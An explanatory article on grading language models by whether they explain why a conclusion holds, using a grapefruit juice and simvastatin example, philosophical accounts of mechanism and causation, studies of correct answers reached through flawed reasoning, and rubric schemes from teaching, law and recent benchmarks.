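# Grading the explanation as well as the answer: criteria that ask language models why a conclusion holds

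## What separates naming a conclusion from explaining why it holds?

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question or instruction. The easiest way to test one is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. But a model can reach a right answer for a bad reason, or give no reason at all, and still get the same score. Some evaluators therefore also write criteria that a reply meets only if it explains why its answer is correct. To do this they need a fairly exact idea of what an explanation is, and even a simple medical question shows that this is less obvious than it seems.

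### Five answers about grapefruit juice

Suppose that someone who takes simvastatin, one of the statin drugs that lower cholesterol, asks a language model whether grapefruit juice is a problem. The model might give any of these answers:

- A: Avoid grapefruit juice while you take simvastatin.
- B: Avoid grapefruit juice while you take simvastatin, because the two interact.
- C: Avoid it. The juice blocks an enzyme in your gut that normally breaks down much of the drug before it reaches your blood. With the enzyme blocked, your body breaks down less of the drug, the level in your blood rises, and muscle damage becomes likelier.
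- D: Avoid it. The acid in the juice dissolves the tablet faster, so too much of the drug gets into your blood.
- E: Grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that acts on simvastatin, so the drug will be weaker and may not control your cholesterol.

The advice in answers A to D is sound. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the label for Zocor, a brand of simvastatin, and the label's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* include the instruction to avoid grapefruit juice.

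The pharmacology in Answer C is also correct but incomplete. The FDA's consumer page *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix* describes the same process. The juice can block CYP3A4 in the small intestine, so more of the drug enters the blood and stays in the body longer, and with certain statins the excess raises the risk of liver and muscle damage. *Dietary Modulation of CYP3A4 and Its Impact on Statins and Antidiabetic Drugs*, a review by Hernández-Lorca, Timón and colleagues (2025), explains how the juice blocks the enzyme. Grapefruit contains compounds called furanocoumarins. CYP3A4 starts to process them as it would a drug, which turns them into reactive products that bind permanently to the enzyme. The body then has to make new enzyme, which takes roughly one to three days.

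Answer D gives the right advice but the wrong reason for it. Answer E names the correct enzyme but gets the effect of blocking it wrong. CYP3A4 breaks simvastatin down, so blocking it leaves more of the drug and strengthens the effect. The mistake is understandable because some drugs do nothing until the body converts them into an active form, and if CYP3A4 did the converting, blocking it would weaken the drug. Simvastatin does need converting, but according to the FDA label this happens through a reaction with water (hydrolysis). Lilja, Neuvonen and Neuvonen (2004), in *Effects of regular consumption of grapefruit juice on the pharmacokinetics of simvastatin*, measured the effect of the juice by giving ten volunteers 200 ml of juice or water daily for three days, with a simvastatin tablet on the third. With juice, total exposure to simvastatin over the next 24 hours was 3.6 times as high,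 and exposure to the active form was 3.3 times as high.

E's conclusion would be true of the allergy medicine fexofenadine, which grapefruit juice makes less effective. But the FDA page attributes this effect to transporters, proteins that carry the drug into cells, and not to an enzyme breaking the drug down. So E combines the enzyme from one interaction with the outcome of another.

### What a grader can look at

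A response's *conclusion* is its final claim, choice, number or recommendation. *Final-answer grading* scores a response only by whether its conclusion matches a known correct one. If the known answer is "avoid grapefruit juice", then A, B, C and D all earn full marks. E fails if the grader takes its conclusion to be that the drug gets weaker, but it would have passed if it had ended with "so avoid the juice".

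A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a grader scores a response. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and evaluators of language models have adopted the practice. The review *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes how HealthBench, a test built on health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians, with negative weights for harmful content.

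A *mechanism criterion* is a rubric item that a response meets only if it gives the reason why the conclusion holds. The *mechanism* is the chain of causes or reasons that makes the conclusion true. For the grapefruit question, the item might read: "States that the juice blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so that more of the drug reaches the blood." Answer C meets it and answer A does not. Answer B does not meet it either, though a hurried grader could credit it because it is phrased as an explanation. Its reason is that the two substances interact, which means only that one alters the effect of the other, and the advice to avoid the juice already implied that. Answer D gives a mechanism, but a false one. Answer E gets the first half of the item right and the second half backwards, so its credit depends on how the rubric divides the chain into items.

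Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often have a *judge model*, a language model that grades other models' responses, apply the criteria. The grader, whether a person or a model, needs enough pharmacology to tell C from D, since the acid story is quite plausible to a layperson. Evaluators can make up for missing expertise by giving the grader a *reference explanation*, an expert's written account of the correct reasoning, along with the response. MedR-Bench, another medical test in the review by Jiang and colleagues, pairs 1,453 patient cases with reference reasoning that its makers derived from case reports.

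Human graders and judge models see only the response, so they grade *expressed reasoning*, the reasoning that a reader can see in the response, whether or not it produced the answer. Jiang and colleagues define their target this way. They treat faithfulness, which is whether the visible reasoning reflects how the model arrived at the answer, as a separate question.

### Evidence for a claim and the mechanism behind it

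The word "because" can introduce either a cause or grounds for a belief. In "The road is wet because it rained," the rain is the cause of the wet road. In "It must have rained, because the road is wet," the wet road is grounds for believing that it rained, but it didn't cause the rain. *Evidence* for a conclusion means grounds for believing that it is true, and those grounds need not explain why it is true.

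The history of the grapefruit interaction shows how long people can know that something happens without knowing why. Researchers discovered the effect by accident in 1989, according to *Drug Bioavailability Enhancing Agents of Natural Origin*, a review of natural substances that raise drug levels. They were testing whether alcohol interacts with felodipine, a blood-pressure drug, and used grapefruit juice to hide the alcohol's taste. Felodipine levels came out higher. In a follow-up with one volunteer, the level was more than five times as high with juice as with water. In a small 1991 trial, *Interaction of citrus juices with felodipine and nifedipine*, six men with borderline hypertension took felodipine with different drinks. With grapefruit juice, the amount of drug that reached the bloodstream averaged 284% of the amount with water, and the men had more side effects.

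A doctor who read that trial had decent grounds for warning patients on felodipine not to drink the juice. But many mechanisms could have produced the figure of 284%. The juice might have sped up absorption, slowed the liver or kidneys, or disabled something in the gut. In the trial, the ratio of felodipine's main breakdown product to felodipine itself fell, which suggests that the body was breaking down less of the drug. When felodipine was given into a vein, the juice had no such effect, which pointed to the gut.

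In *Grapefruit juice increases felodipine oral availability in humans* (1997), Lown, Bailey and colleagues noted that the role of CYP3A4 was still an assumption, and they tested it directly. Ten healthy men drank a glass of juice three times a day for six days. Before and after, the researchers took tissue samples from the bowel and measured the enzyme's activity in the liver with a breath test. The concentration of CYP3A4 in the cells lining the small intestine fell by 62%, while its activity in the liver and the concentrations of several other intestinal proteins did not change. Men who started with more of the enzyme in the gut also tended to show a larger rise in felodipine levels, with correlations of about 0.7, as one would expect if losing the enzyme causes the rise. The sample was small, and the drug was felodipine rather than simvastatin. Still, the study went beyond the 1991 trial's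 evidence that the juice raises drug levels by supporting an explanation of how it does so.

A mechanism therefore needs evidence just as a conclusion does, and some links in a chain may be better supported than others. In answer C, the link from juice to higher simvastatin levels rests on direct measurement in randomised trials. Those trials measured drug levels in small groups and could not have detected a rare injury, so the link from higher levels to muscle damage rests on other evidence. The FDA label reports that among 24,747 patients followed for a median of four years, muscle disease occurred in about 0.03% of those on 20 mg a day, 0.08% on 40 mg and 0.61% on 80 mg. Muscle damage was more common at higher doses, and the label accordingly says, with some caution, that the juice "may increase" the risk. Answer C is right to say that damage becomes "likelier" rather than "likely", because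 even at the highest dose fewer than one patient in a hundred had the disease.

Suppose a sixth answer said: "Avoid it; in a 2004 trial, a glass a day more than tripled the amount of simvastatin in people's blood." This is better than C in one respect, because C cites nothing, and many users would find it more persuasive. It still fails the mechanism criterion, because it doesn't explain why the level rises. A rubric can give credit for both evidence and mechanism if its author keeps them separate. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a general-purpose rubric for explanations in which the grader marks "reason" and "evidence" separately as present or absent, and looks for evidence only after finding a reason. It is hard to predict how the sixth answer would score, since a grader could well count a trial result as a reason to avoid the juice. "Reason" is ambiguous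 in the same way as "because", so a criterion that asks only for a reason will accept either a mechanism or evidence.

### Two philosophical accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have long argued over what an explanation must contain, and two of their accounts help with grading explanations. The first, *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish ...". Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. In the grapefruit case, the parts include the furanocoumarins, the enzyme, the cells of the gut wall and the drug, and the activities include binding, breaking down and absorbing. The process starts with a tablet and a glass of juice and finishes with a raised level of the drug in the blood. Organisation is easy to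 overlook, but it matters because the enzyme sits in the gut wall, where a swallowed drug has to get past it before reaching the blood and an injected drug does not.

This account shows that answer B lacks a definite activity, since B mentions two substances and says only that they "interact". It also identifies the error in E, which names the correct parts but describes an enzyme that destroys the drug as if it made the drug work. The account is less help with answer D. D has parts (acid, tablet), an activity (dissolving) and an order of events, so it has the full form of a mechanism. Only facts about grapefruit juice can show that it is not the real one.

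The account also doesn't settle how much detail is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* observes that philosophers in this tradition have mostly declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, and prefer to describe how scientists use the term. Machamer and colleagues say that descriptions "bottom out" in parts and activities that a given field takes as basic. Answer C bottoms out at "blocks an enzyme". A pharmacologist would go on to the furanocoumarins, and a chemist would go further. Somebody asking about breakfast presumably needs neither, so whoever writes a mechanism criterion has to choose a level of detail for a particular reader.

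In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that to explain an outcome is to show what it depends on, so that one can tell what would have happened if things had been different. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention that changes X would also change Y or the probability of Y. The intervention alone must determine the value of X, overriding its usual causes. It must also affect Y only through X and be independent of the other causes of Y. A randomised trial comes close to this ideal because chance alone decides who gets the treatment.

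By this standard, even the bare trial result explains a little. Anyone who knows that the juice raises simvastatin levels can answer one question about a change, namely what would happen with water instead. That result and answer C then differ only in degree, by how many further questions each lets a person answer.

The user might next ask whether grapefruit juice is also a problem with pravastatin, another statin. Hernández-Lorca and colleagues note that other enzymes break down pravastatin and CYP3A4 plays little part. If answer C is right about the mechanism, the juice should leave pravastatin levels roughly unchanged. If answer D is right, acid should also make a pravastatin tablet dissolve faster, and levels should rise. Answers A and B give no basis for predicting either result.

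In *Grapefruit juice increases serum concentrations of atorvastatin* (Lilja, 1999), eleven volunteers drank double-strength grapefruit juice three times a day and then took pravastatin. Their exposure to the drug did not change, and the only significant difference was a delay in the peak of one measure. In a companion trial with atorvastatin, a statin that CYP3A4 does break down, exposure rose 2.5-fold. Fukazawa, Uchida and colleagues (2004) ran a similar pair of trials in Japan, with ten people in each, and found a 1.4-fold rise for atorvastatin and no significant change for pravastatin itself. A related compound, pravastatin lactone, rose 1.31-fold, though the confidence interval (1.01 to 1.71) only just excluded no change. "Little or no effect" is a fair summary of the pravastatin results, and C's mechanism predicts it.

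Two other findings also count against D, the acid explanation. Orange juice is acidic too, yet it did not raise felodipine levels in the *Interaction of citrus juices with felodipine and nifedipine* trial. The timing of the effect is even stronger evidence against D. In *Duration of effect of grapefruit juice* (2000), ten volunteers took simvastatin at various intervals after three days of heavy juice drinking. A tablet taken with the juice gave 13.5 times the normal exposure. A tablet taken 24 hours after the last glass still gave 2.1 times the normal exposure, and after seven days the difference had gone. Acid from yesterday's juice can hardly dissolve today's tablet, whereas an enzyme that takes a day or more to replace would produce this slow fading. The finding about injected felodipine does not help to choose between C and D, since an injected drug involves no tablet for acid to dissolve.

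None of these comparisons is a perfect intervention in Woodward's sense. Pravastatin differs from simvastatin in more than its relation to one enzyme. Grapefruit juice also interferes with transporters, as the fexofenadine case shows, and *Repeated Intake of Grapefruit Juice Inhibits CYP2B6, CYP2C9, CYP2C19, and CYP3A4* reports effects on three further enzymes. But certain antifungal drugs strongly block CYP3A4 without any grapefruit. According to the FDA label, they too increase exposure to simvastatin and the risk of muscle disease, enough that patients must not take them with simvastatin. Different ways of blocking the same enzyme lead to the same result, which is good reason to think that the enzyme is what matters.

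Machamer and colleagues suggest what criteria should look for in a response, namely the parts of a mechanism, what they do and how they fit together. Woodward's test helps to decide which details deserve credit. Grapefruit contains vitamin C, for example, but as far as anyone knows, a grapefruit without it would have the same effect on simvastatin. Mentioning vitamin C would therefore make a response look better informed without helping to explain the effect, and a mechanism criterion should not reward it.

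### Why-questions that are not about causes

Many questions that people put to language models have answers with no causal mechanism behind them. In law, explaining why a conclusion holds means showing which facts satisfy which element of a rule. Suppose a customer slips on a wet shop floor, and a model concludes that the shop is liable for negligence. In common-law countries, negligence typically requires that the shop owed the customer a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the customer suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. An explanation has to match facts to these elements. For example, the shop breached its duty because staff had known about the puddle for an hour and left it there. "The shop is liable because it was negligent" does no more than answer B did. A statistic showing that customers usually win such cases would be evidence for the conclusion, perhaps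 strong evidence, but it would not be what makes this shop liable.

In mathematics the mechanism is the series of steps that forces the result. Someone who adds a million pairs of odd numbers and gets an even number each time has evidence that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It is always even because any two odd numbers can be written as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, where m and n are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(m + n + 1), a multiple of two. Mathematics also has its own version of answer D. A pupil can simplify 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and get 1/4, the correct value, but the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4.

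## Why is a correct conclusion not enough evidence?

A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes gets full marks from a teacher who sees only the answer. The same method gives the right answer for 19/95, where striking out the nines leaves 1/5. The teacher discovers the mistake only when the pupil tries a fraction for which the method fails. Evaluators of language models have the same problem. They use a score on a few hundred questions to predict how a model will do on questions it hasn't been asked, and a correct answer supports that prediction only if the model reached it by a method that will also work on those questions.

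### Guesses, memories and errors that cancel

Suppose a test offers four options per question, and a model can work out 60% of the answers from the mechanism behind them. It gets all of those right and picks at random on the other 40%, where one pick in four is correct. The random picks add 10 percentage points, so the model scores 70%, and one in seven of its correct answers is due to luck.

More generally, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among *n* options on the rest will score *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. An evaluator can solve for *k* = (*s* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*) and recover the 60% from the 70%. This corrects the average but does not identify the lucky answers. The formula also assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or knows nothing about it. If the model can always rule out two of the four options, half of its guesses succeed, the score rises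 to 80%, and one correct answer in four is partly luck. The formula would then estimate that the model knows 73% of the answers instead of 60%.

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of a weak model's correct answers. Suppose a model picks at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it knows 20% of the answers, it scores about 40%, and half of its correct answers are guesses. If it knows 95%, guesses make up only about 1% of its correct answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports on a real exam where random guessing would earn 28% of the multiple-choice marks. Two small models, Mathstral and a version of LLaMA, scored 22% and 31%, not significantly better than chance. GPT-4o, a much stronger model though now an old one, scored 57%. If it also guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about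 40% of the answers, and about 30% of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

The grapefruit question is even easier to guess, since the only possible answers are to avoid the juice or not to bother. On a test made up only of harmful combinations, a model that always advised avoidance would score as well as a pharmacologist if only the final answers were graded.

A model may also remember an answer from its training data, which is fine in itself but little help once the question changes. *GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning against a text supplied with the question. In one example, the model ignored the text at one step and relied on general knowledge, which happened to agree with the answer key. Of all the chains of reasoning with at least one step that was unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. Memory does not explain all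 of these, because in some the model noticed its mistake and corrected it.

Errors can also cancel. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's solution to a puzzle about an intelligence station with four passwords. Each week, the station picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. If it uses password A in week 1, how likely is A in week 7? The model wrote a formula with a plus sign where there should have been a minus, so the formula gives a probability of −1/2 for week 1. When the model substituted week 7, it also dropped the minus sign from (−1/3)⁷. The two errors cancelled, and the model reached the correct answer, 61/243.

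The model had already reached 61/243 by a valid method, working through the weeks one at a time, and offered the formula only as a check. Guo and colleagues still count the reasoning as flawed.

### What a reader can do with an explanation

Suppose the person taking simvastatin wants to keep drinking juice, and wonders whether it would be safe to drink it at breakfast and take the tablet at bedtime. Answer A (avoid the juice) doesn't help. Answer D, which attributes the interaction to acid, wrongly implies that the plan is safe because the acid will be long gone by bedtime. The timing trial showed that heavy juice drinking still roughly doubles exposure to the drug a day later. Answer C, which attributes the interaction to a blocked enzyme, doesn't settle whether the plan is safe, but it leads to the right question for a pharmacist, which is how long the enzyme stays blocked. Final-answer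 grading gives A, C and D the same mark, although a reader who relied on D could come to harm.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives a physics example in which a model reached the right count through a false claim. The model had to find how many of a certain set of values lie below 14. It answered three, counting the value zero and two others that it wrongly took to be exactly equal. Those two are really about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. If the threshold had been 11.8, the correct count would have been two, but a solution that treats the pair as equal can only give one or three.

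An explanation also gives the reader more to check. Someone who doubts answer C can look up whether the juice blocks an enzyme, and separately whether that enzyme breaks down simvastatin. The second search would expose the mistake in answer E, that the drug becomes weaker. Someone who doubts answer A can only look up the whole question, so the model's answer is of little use to them. How much a reader can check also depends on how well the model writes the explanation. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the human judges of solutions to a 2026 US olympiad consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than other models' proofs, correctness aside.

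Evaluators also need the explanation, because they usually judge an answer correct if it matches the answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or physically defective. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that a strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had apparently failed on every attempt. In three benchmarks built from public exercises, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 such failures to a faulty question, a wrong key or a grading program that did not recognise a correct answer. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equal quantity (√6/18)P.

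Those were right answers that the graders marked wrong. A model can also earn a mark for a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the answer key, and a grader who compares only the conclusions cannot notice this.

### How often does a right answer come with bad reasoning?

In June 2025, Guo and colleagues reported testing two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems that ask for a definite answer. The developers of both models had trained them with rewards for correct final answers, which can also reward unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but their reasoning was sound on only 39.7%, so about half of the correct answers lacked sound reasoning.

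| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answer | Sound reasoning | Sound reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning (school olympiad problems from an online forum) | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

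Graduate students in mathematics with long experience of competitions judged the reasoning. They had the official solutions, and three different experts reviewed each label in turn. They counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. By their classification, 59.8% of the flawed solutions contained a logical fallacy and 34.1% relied on guessing. In one of the guesses, the problem gave two inequalities that a function must satisfy and asked for a value of the function. The model assumed without justification that the function was quadratic, solved for the coefficients and got the right number.

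These results cover only two models from early 2025, and the zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad is based on only 13 correct answers. They do not establish how often language models in general are right by accident.

The gap is much narrower in a larger and more recent experiment. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem has a single verified answer and a worked solution, and Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data. Each problem comes in four versions, with or without a passage that looks useful but doesn't affect the solution (typically 37 words long), and with or without a final request for a complete explanation. Every model answered each version five times, which produced 45,402 usable responses.

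A judge model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses with the verified answer and the worked solution in its prompt. When a response had been asked to include an explanation, the judge gave it four separate yes-or-no marks.

| Mark | Without the irrelevant passage | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| The response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
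| The reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| The answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Without the passage, correct answers outnumber correct reasoning by only 4.3 percentage points, and even that may overstate the problem. Akimitsu counts a response with no explanation as a failure of reasoning, and about 7% of the responses had none. Among the responses that did include an explanation, the reasoning was correct in about 62%, almost the same as the overall rate of correct answers. But the gap could also understate the problem, because some responses may have had correct reasoning but a wrong final answer, and each of those offsets in the gap one response with a correct answer and failed reasoning. The 4.3 points are therefore a minimum for the share of responses that had a correct answer but wrong or missing reasoning.

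The irrelevant passage lowered the rate of correct answers by 13 points and the rate of correct reasoning by 12. Across all prompts, 37 of the 38 models did worse with the passage, and models that reason at length by default lost about as much as models that cannot do so. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points overall but did not detectably reduce the loss caused by the passage.

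The last mark, for whether the answer follows from the reasoning, barely changed. The models usually made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently to a wrong answer, much as E misunderstands the enzyme and then concludes that the drug will be weaker. A grader who checked only for consistency would have passed most of these failed responses.

Akimitsu takes the drop as a sign that clean scores partly reflect the wording of a problem and not just a grasp of its mechanism. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that grading explanations would solve the problem. Correct reasoning fell almost as far as correct answers did, so a sound explanation of the clean problem did not guarantee a sound one once the passage was there. Altering the question revealed a weakness that grading the clean responses would have missed, whether the grade was for the answer or the explanation.

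### Why the gap is wide in one study and narrow in another

The two sets of problems differ in how easy the answers are to guess. Olympiad answers tend to be tidy, and a model can often find one by trying small cases or assuming symmetry. Some of the International Mathematical Olympiad problems ask for all the functions that satisfy a condition. A model may find the right ones by trying a few simple functions, but most of the difficulty lies in proving that there are no others. Akimitsu's problems usually require carrying given quantities through several steps of an economic model, and an early mistake will usually produce a wrong answer.

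The studies also differ in how strictly they judge soundness. Guo and colleagues fail a solution for any bad step, while Akimitsu's judge checks whether the reasoning follows a path equivalent to the worked solution. The password solution fails the first standard but would quite possibly pass the second. The studies also use different models and graders, so they can't show on their own how much each factor contributes.

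Yeadon and colleagues come closer to isolating strictness, because they judge the same solutions by two standards. They gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam to three then-frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), leaving out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. But in eight of the 24, the error was in a line of thought that the model later abandoned or repaired. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not affect the requested answer. Only two solutions, about 1% of the correct answers, had no valid argument for their conclusion. One was the miscounted pair of values. The other answered a question that asked in part whether a property of a violin goes up or down, which leaves plenty of room for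 a lucky guess even without a list of options.

The labels behind these figures are imperfect. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models debated the labels for all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The labelling also drew on the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss. Still, the figures of one in six and one in a hundred describe the same set of correct answers, and they differ only because the definition of bad reasoning differs.

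The strength of the model matters too, as the guessing calculation suggests. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from each of three small models. Qwen-2.5-7B, a relatively strong one, had the highest rate, possibly because its longer explanations leave more room for mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier research that found a gap of about 16 points between correct answers and correct reasoning, and reports that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models.

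The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning persists in research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench*, a benchmark they have since updated, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) ask models to prove research-level results and then to answer follow-up questions with definite answers. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-ups but fully solved only an estimated 49% of the proof tasks. The follow-ups are different and often easier tasks, so the 26-point difference does not measure how often the model was right by luck. In one problem, the main task is to find a formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind, and the follow-ups ask for that number in three cases. A model with access to a computer may be able to calculate those numbers without finding the formula.

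Together, these studies suggest that a correct answer is fair evidence of sound reasoning when the model is strong, the answer is hard to reach without a valid argument, and the evaluator can tolerate small errors in the steps. Some answers are so hard to guess that a correct one is enough evidence on its own. A correct answer is poor evidence when the model is weak, the question has few plausible answers, or someone plans to reuse the individual steps.

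Even where a correct answer is a good proxy for sound reasoning, it may no longer separate one model from another. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two well-known mathematics competitions that grade only final answers, so a better model could score at most three percentage points higher.

### The right diagnosis without the alternatives

In medicine, the steps toward a conclusion are often useful in themselves. Doctors start with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and narrow it as results come in. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. They presented each case in stages and asked for the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Medical students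 marked the responses against the manual's answer key.

The models failed least often on the final diagnosis and most often on the differential diagnosis, the list of alternatives, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. Part of that rate is due to strict marking, since a model failed unless it named every correct option and no incorrect one. A regression on accuracy, which apparently allows partial credit, puts the differential questions about 21 points below the final-diagnosis questions, a smaller but still large gap.

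The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings and web search off, so the results probably understate what the models could do in ordinary use. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning did better overall but were also weak on the differential.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single diagnosis too early. In their review of clinical rubrics, Jiang and colleagues call this study the clearest empirical argument for scoring the steps toward a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. The argument is good but somewhat indirect. The study tested the models on a separate question at an earlier stage, when less information was available, which anyone would probably find harder. It did not test whether the models' explanations of their correct diagnoses were sound.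 The results do show that a high score for final diagnoses is little indication of how useful a model would be when the patient has just arrived and several conditions are still possible.

A mechanism criterion for a diagnosis can partly address this by requiring the response to say which findings rule out the main alternatives. A doctor who has only the name of a disease has nothing else to work from if the next test contradicts it. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, propose giving a response low marks for reasoning if it leaves out a critical step of this kind, even when the diagnosis is correct.

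## How are criteria for explanations written and turned into a score?

An evaluator who wants to take marks off for a missing step has to decide beforehand which steps matter and how much each is worth. Teachers have long faced the same problem, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubrics that evaluators now use back to educational measurement. The survey distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric lists single statements that the grader marks as true or false of the response.

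### Schemes from science teaching and law

The education researchers Katherine McNeill and Joseph Krajcik developed a scheme in which pupils write scientific explanations in three parts. The claim answers the question, the evidence is data that support the claim, and the reasoning explains why the data support it, usually using a scientific principle. A teacher can mark each part separately, so a pupil who has the right claim but no reasoning can see what is missing.

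In the grapefruit juice example, the claim might be that the juice raises the level of simvastatin in the blood, and the evidence might be the trial that compared juice with water. The reasoning could describe the blocked enzyme, but a pupil could also write that the trial changed only the drink, so the drink must have caused the difference. This reasoning is sound and connects the evidence to the claim, but it contains no mechanism. A teacher who wants to know why the juice has this effect needs a further criterion.

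Rosemary Russ and colleagues (2008) turned Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms into a list of codes for transcripts of classroom talk. A coder notes whether pupils describe the phenomenon, the starting conditions, the entities involved, their properties, what they do and how they are arranged. The most demanding code is for chaining, where a pupil uses what is known about one stage to work out what must have happened before it or what must happen next.

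Russ and colleagues tried the scheme on a first-grade class discussing falling objects. The codes record how pupils reason, so a pupil with a mistaken theory can still earn them. Answer D, which gives the acid in the juice as the cause, would score well because it has the form of a mechanism. This is reasonable for a teacher who wants six-year-olds to think about causes. A test of medical advice also needs criteria that state the facts.

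American law students learn to find the legal issue, state the rule, apply the rule to the facts and draw a conclusion. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) used this sequence to organise 162 tasks for language models, and treated applying a rule as a different skill from reaching the conclusion.

In one example, a court has to decide where a company called BusinessMart has its principal place of business. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. Under a Supreme Court ruling, the principal place of business is where the company's high-level officers direct and control its activities. The conclusion is California. The application consists of the two observations that support this conclusion: the chief executive and the board are high-level officers, and they work in California.

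When models had to write out the application, Guha and colleagues marked "correctness" and "analysis" separately. An explanation can be correct but lack analysis if it avoids mistakes by containing very little. "The court should exclude this statement because it is hearsay" may be entirely correct, but it contains analysis only if it adds what makes the statement hearsay, for example that a witness is repeating what somebody said outside court in order to prove that it was true. Answer B, which advises against the juice "because the two interact", also lacks analysis because it doesn't explain how they interact.

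### Rubrics for drones, alternative histories and court cases

Three benchmarks from 2026 show how differently evaluators now write such criteria. In the first, *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model designs a drone and writes a short report explaining the design. The model decides how much protection to give each of seven components. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before it submits a final design, but it can inspect the damage only on drones that survive.

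In one family of scenarios, a working antenna sends out signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas survive more often. The best design leaves the antenna weak, even though the damaged antennas on most surviving drones seem to suggest that it needs more protection.

A judge model compares the report with a description of the true mechanism and awards up to 16 points, 11 of them for causal reasoning:

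- 5 points for the true causal chain, including the important intermediate steps
- 4 points for pointing out the misleading correlation and explaining why it is not causal
- 2 points for a chain with at least two causal steps or named intermediate variables, together with a prediction or experiment that could test it

The judge can give full, half or no credit for each item. The other five points are for citing experimental results, admitting specific mistakes and linking data to conclusions. Suppose a report notes that 85% of drones survived with an unprotected antenna and 60% with a strongly protected one. It can earn points for that evidence, but it earns none for the chain until it mentions the signals and the enemy's detection.

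None of the 30 models that Chen and colleagues tested did well. The best model averaged 68% survival, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. On each of the three causal items, between 87% and 92% of sessions scored zero. In a harder family of scenarios, only two sessions reached the top tier for survival, and both scored zero for causal reasoning, so the models in those sessions apparently found good designs by trial and error.

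Some of the zeros may have occurred because the judge did not receive the description of the true mechanism. The first two items refer to that description, and the judge has instructions to withhold credit when it lacks the evidence to decide. Chen and colleagues reproduce the marks for three sessions, and in one of them the judge's stated reason for the zeros was that the description was missing. Every response fails an item that depends on a reference explanation if the judge does not have that explanation.

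Some questions have no single correct answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 of them for the WhatIfBench benchmark. One asks what would have happened if women had flown as US combat pilots in the Second World War. Historians could defend several answers, so the benchmark scores the reasoning behind an answer in two ways and averages the two scores.

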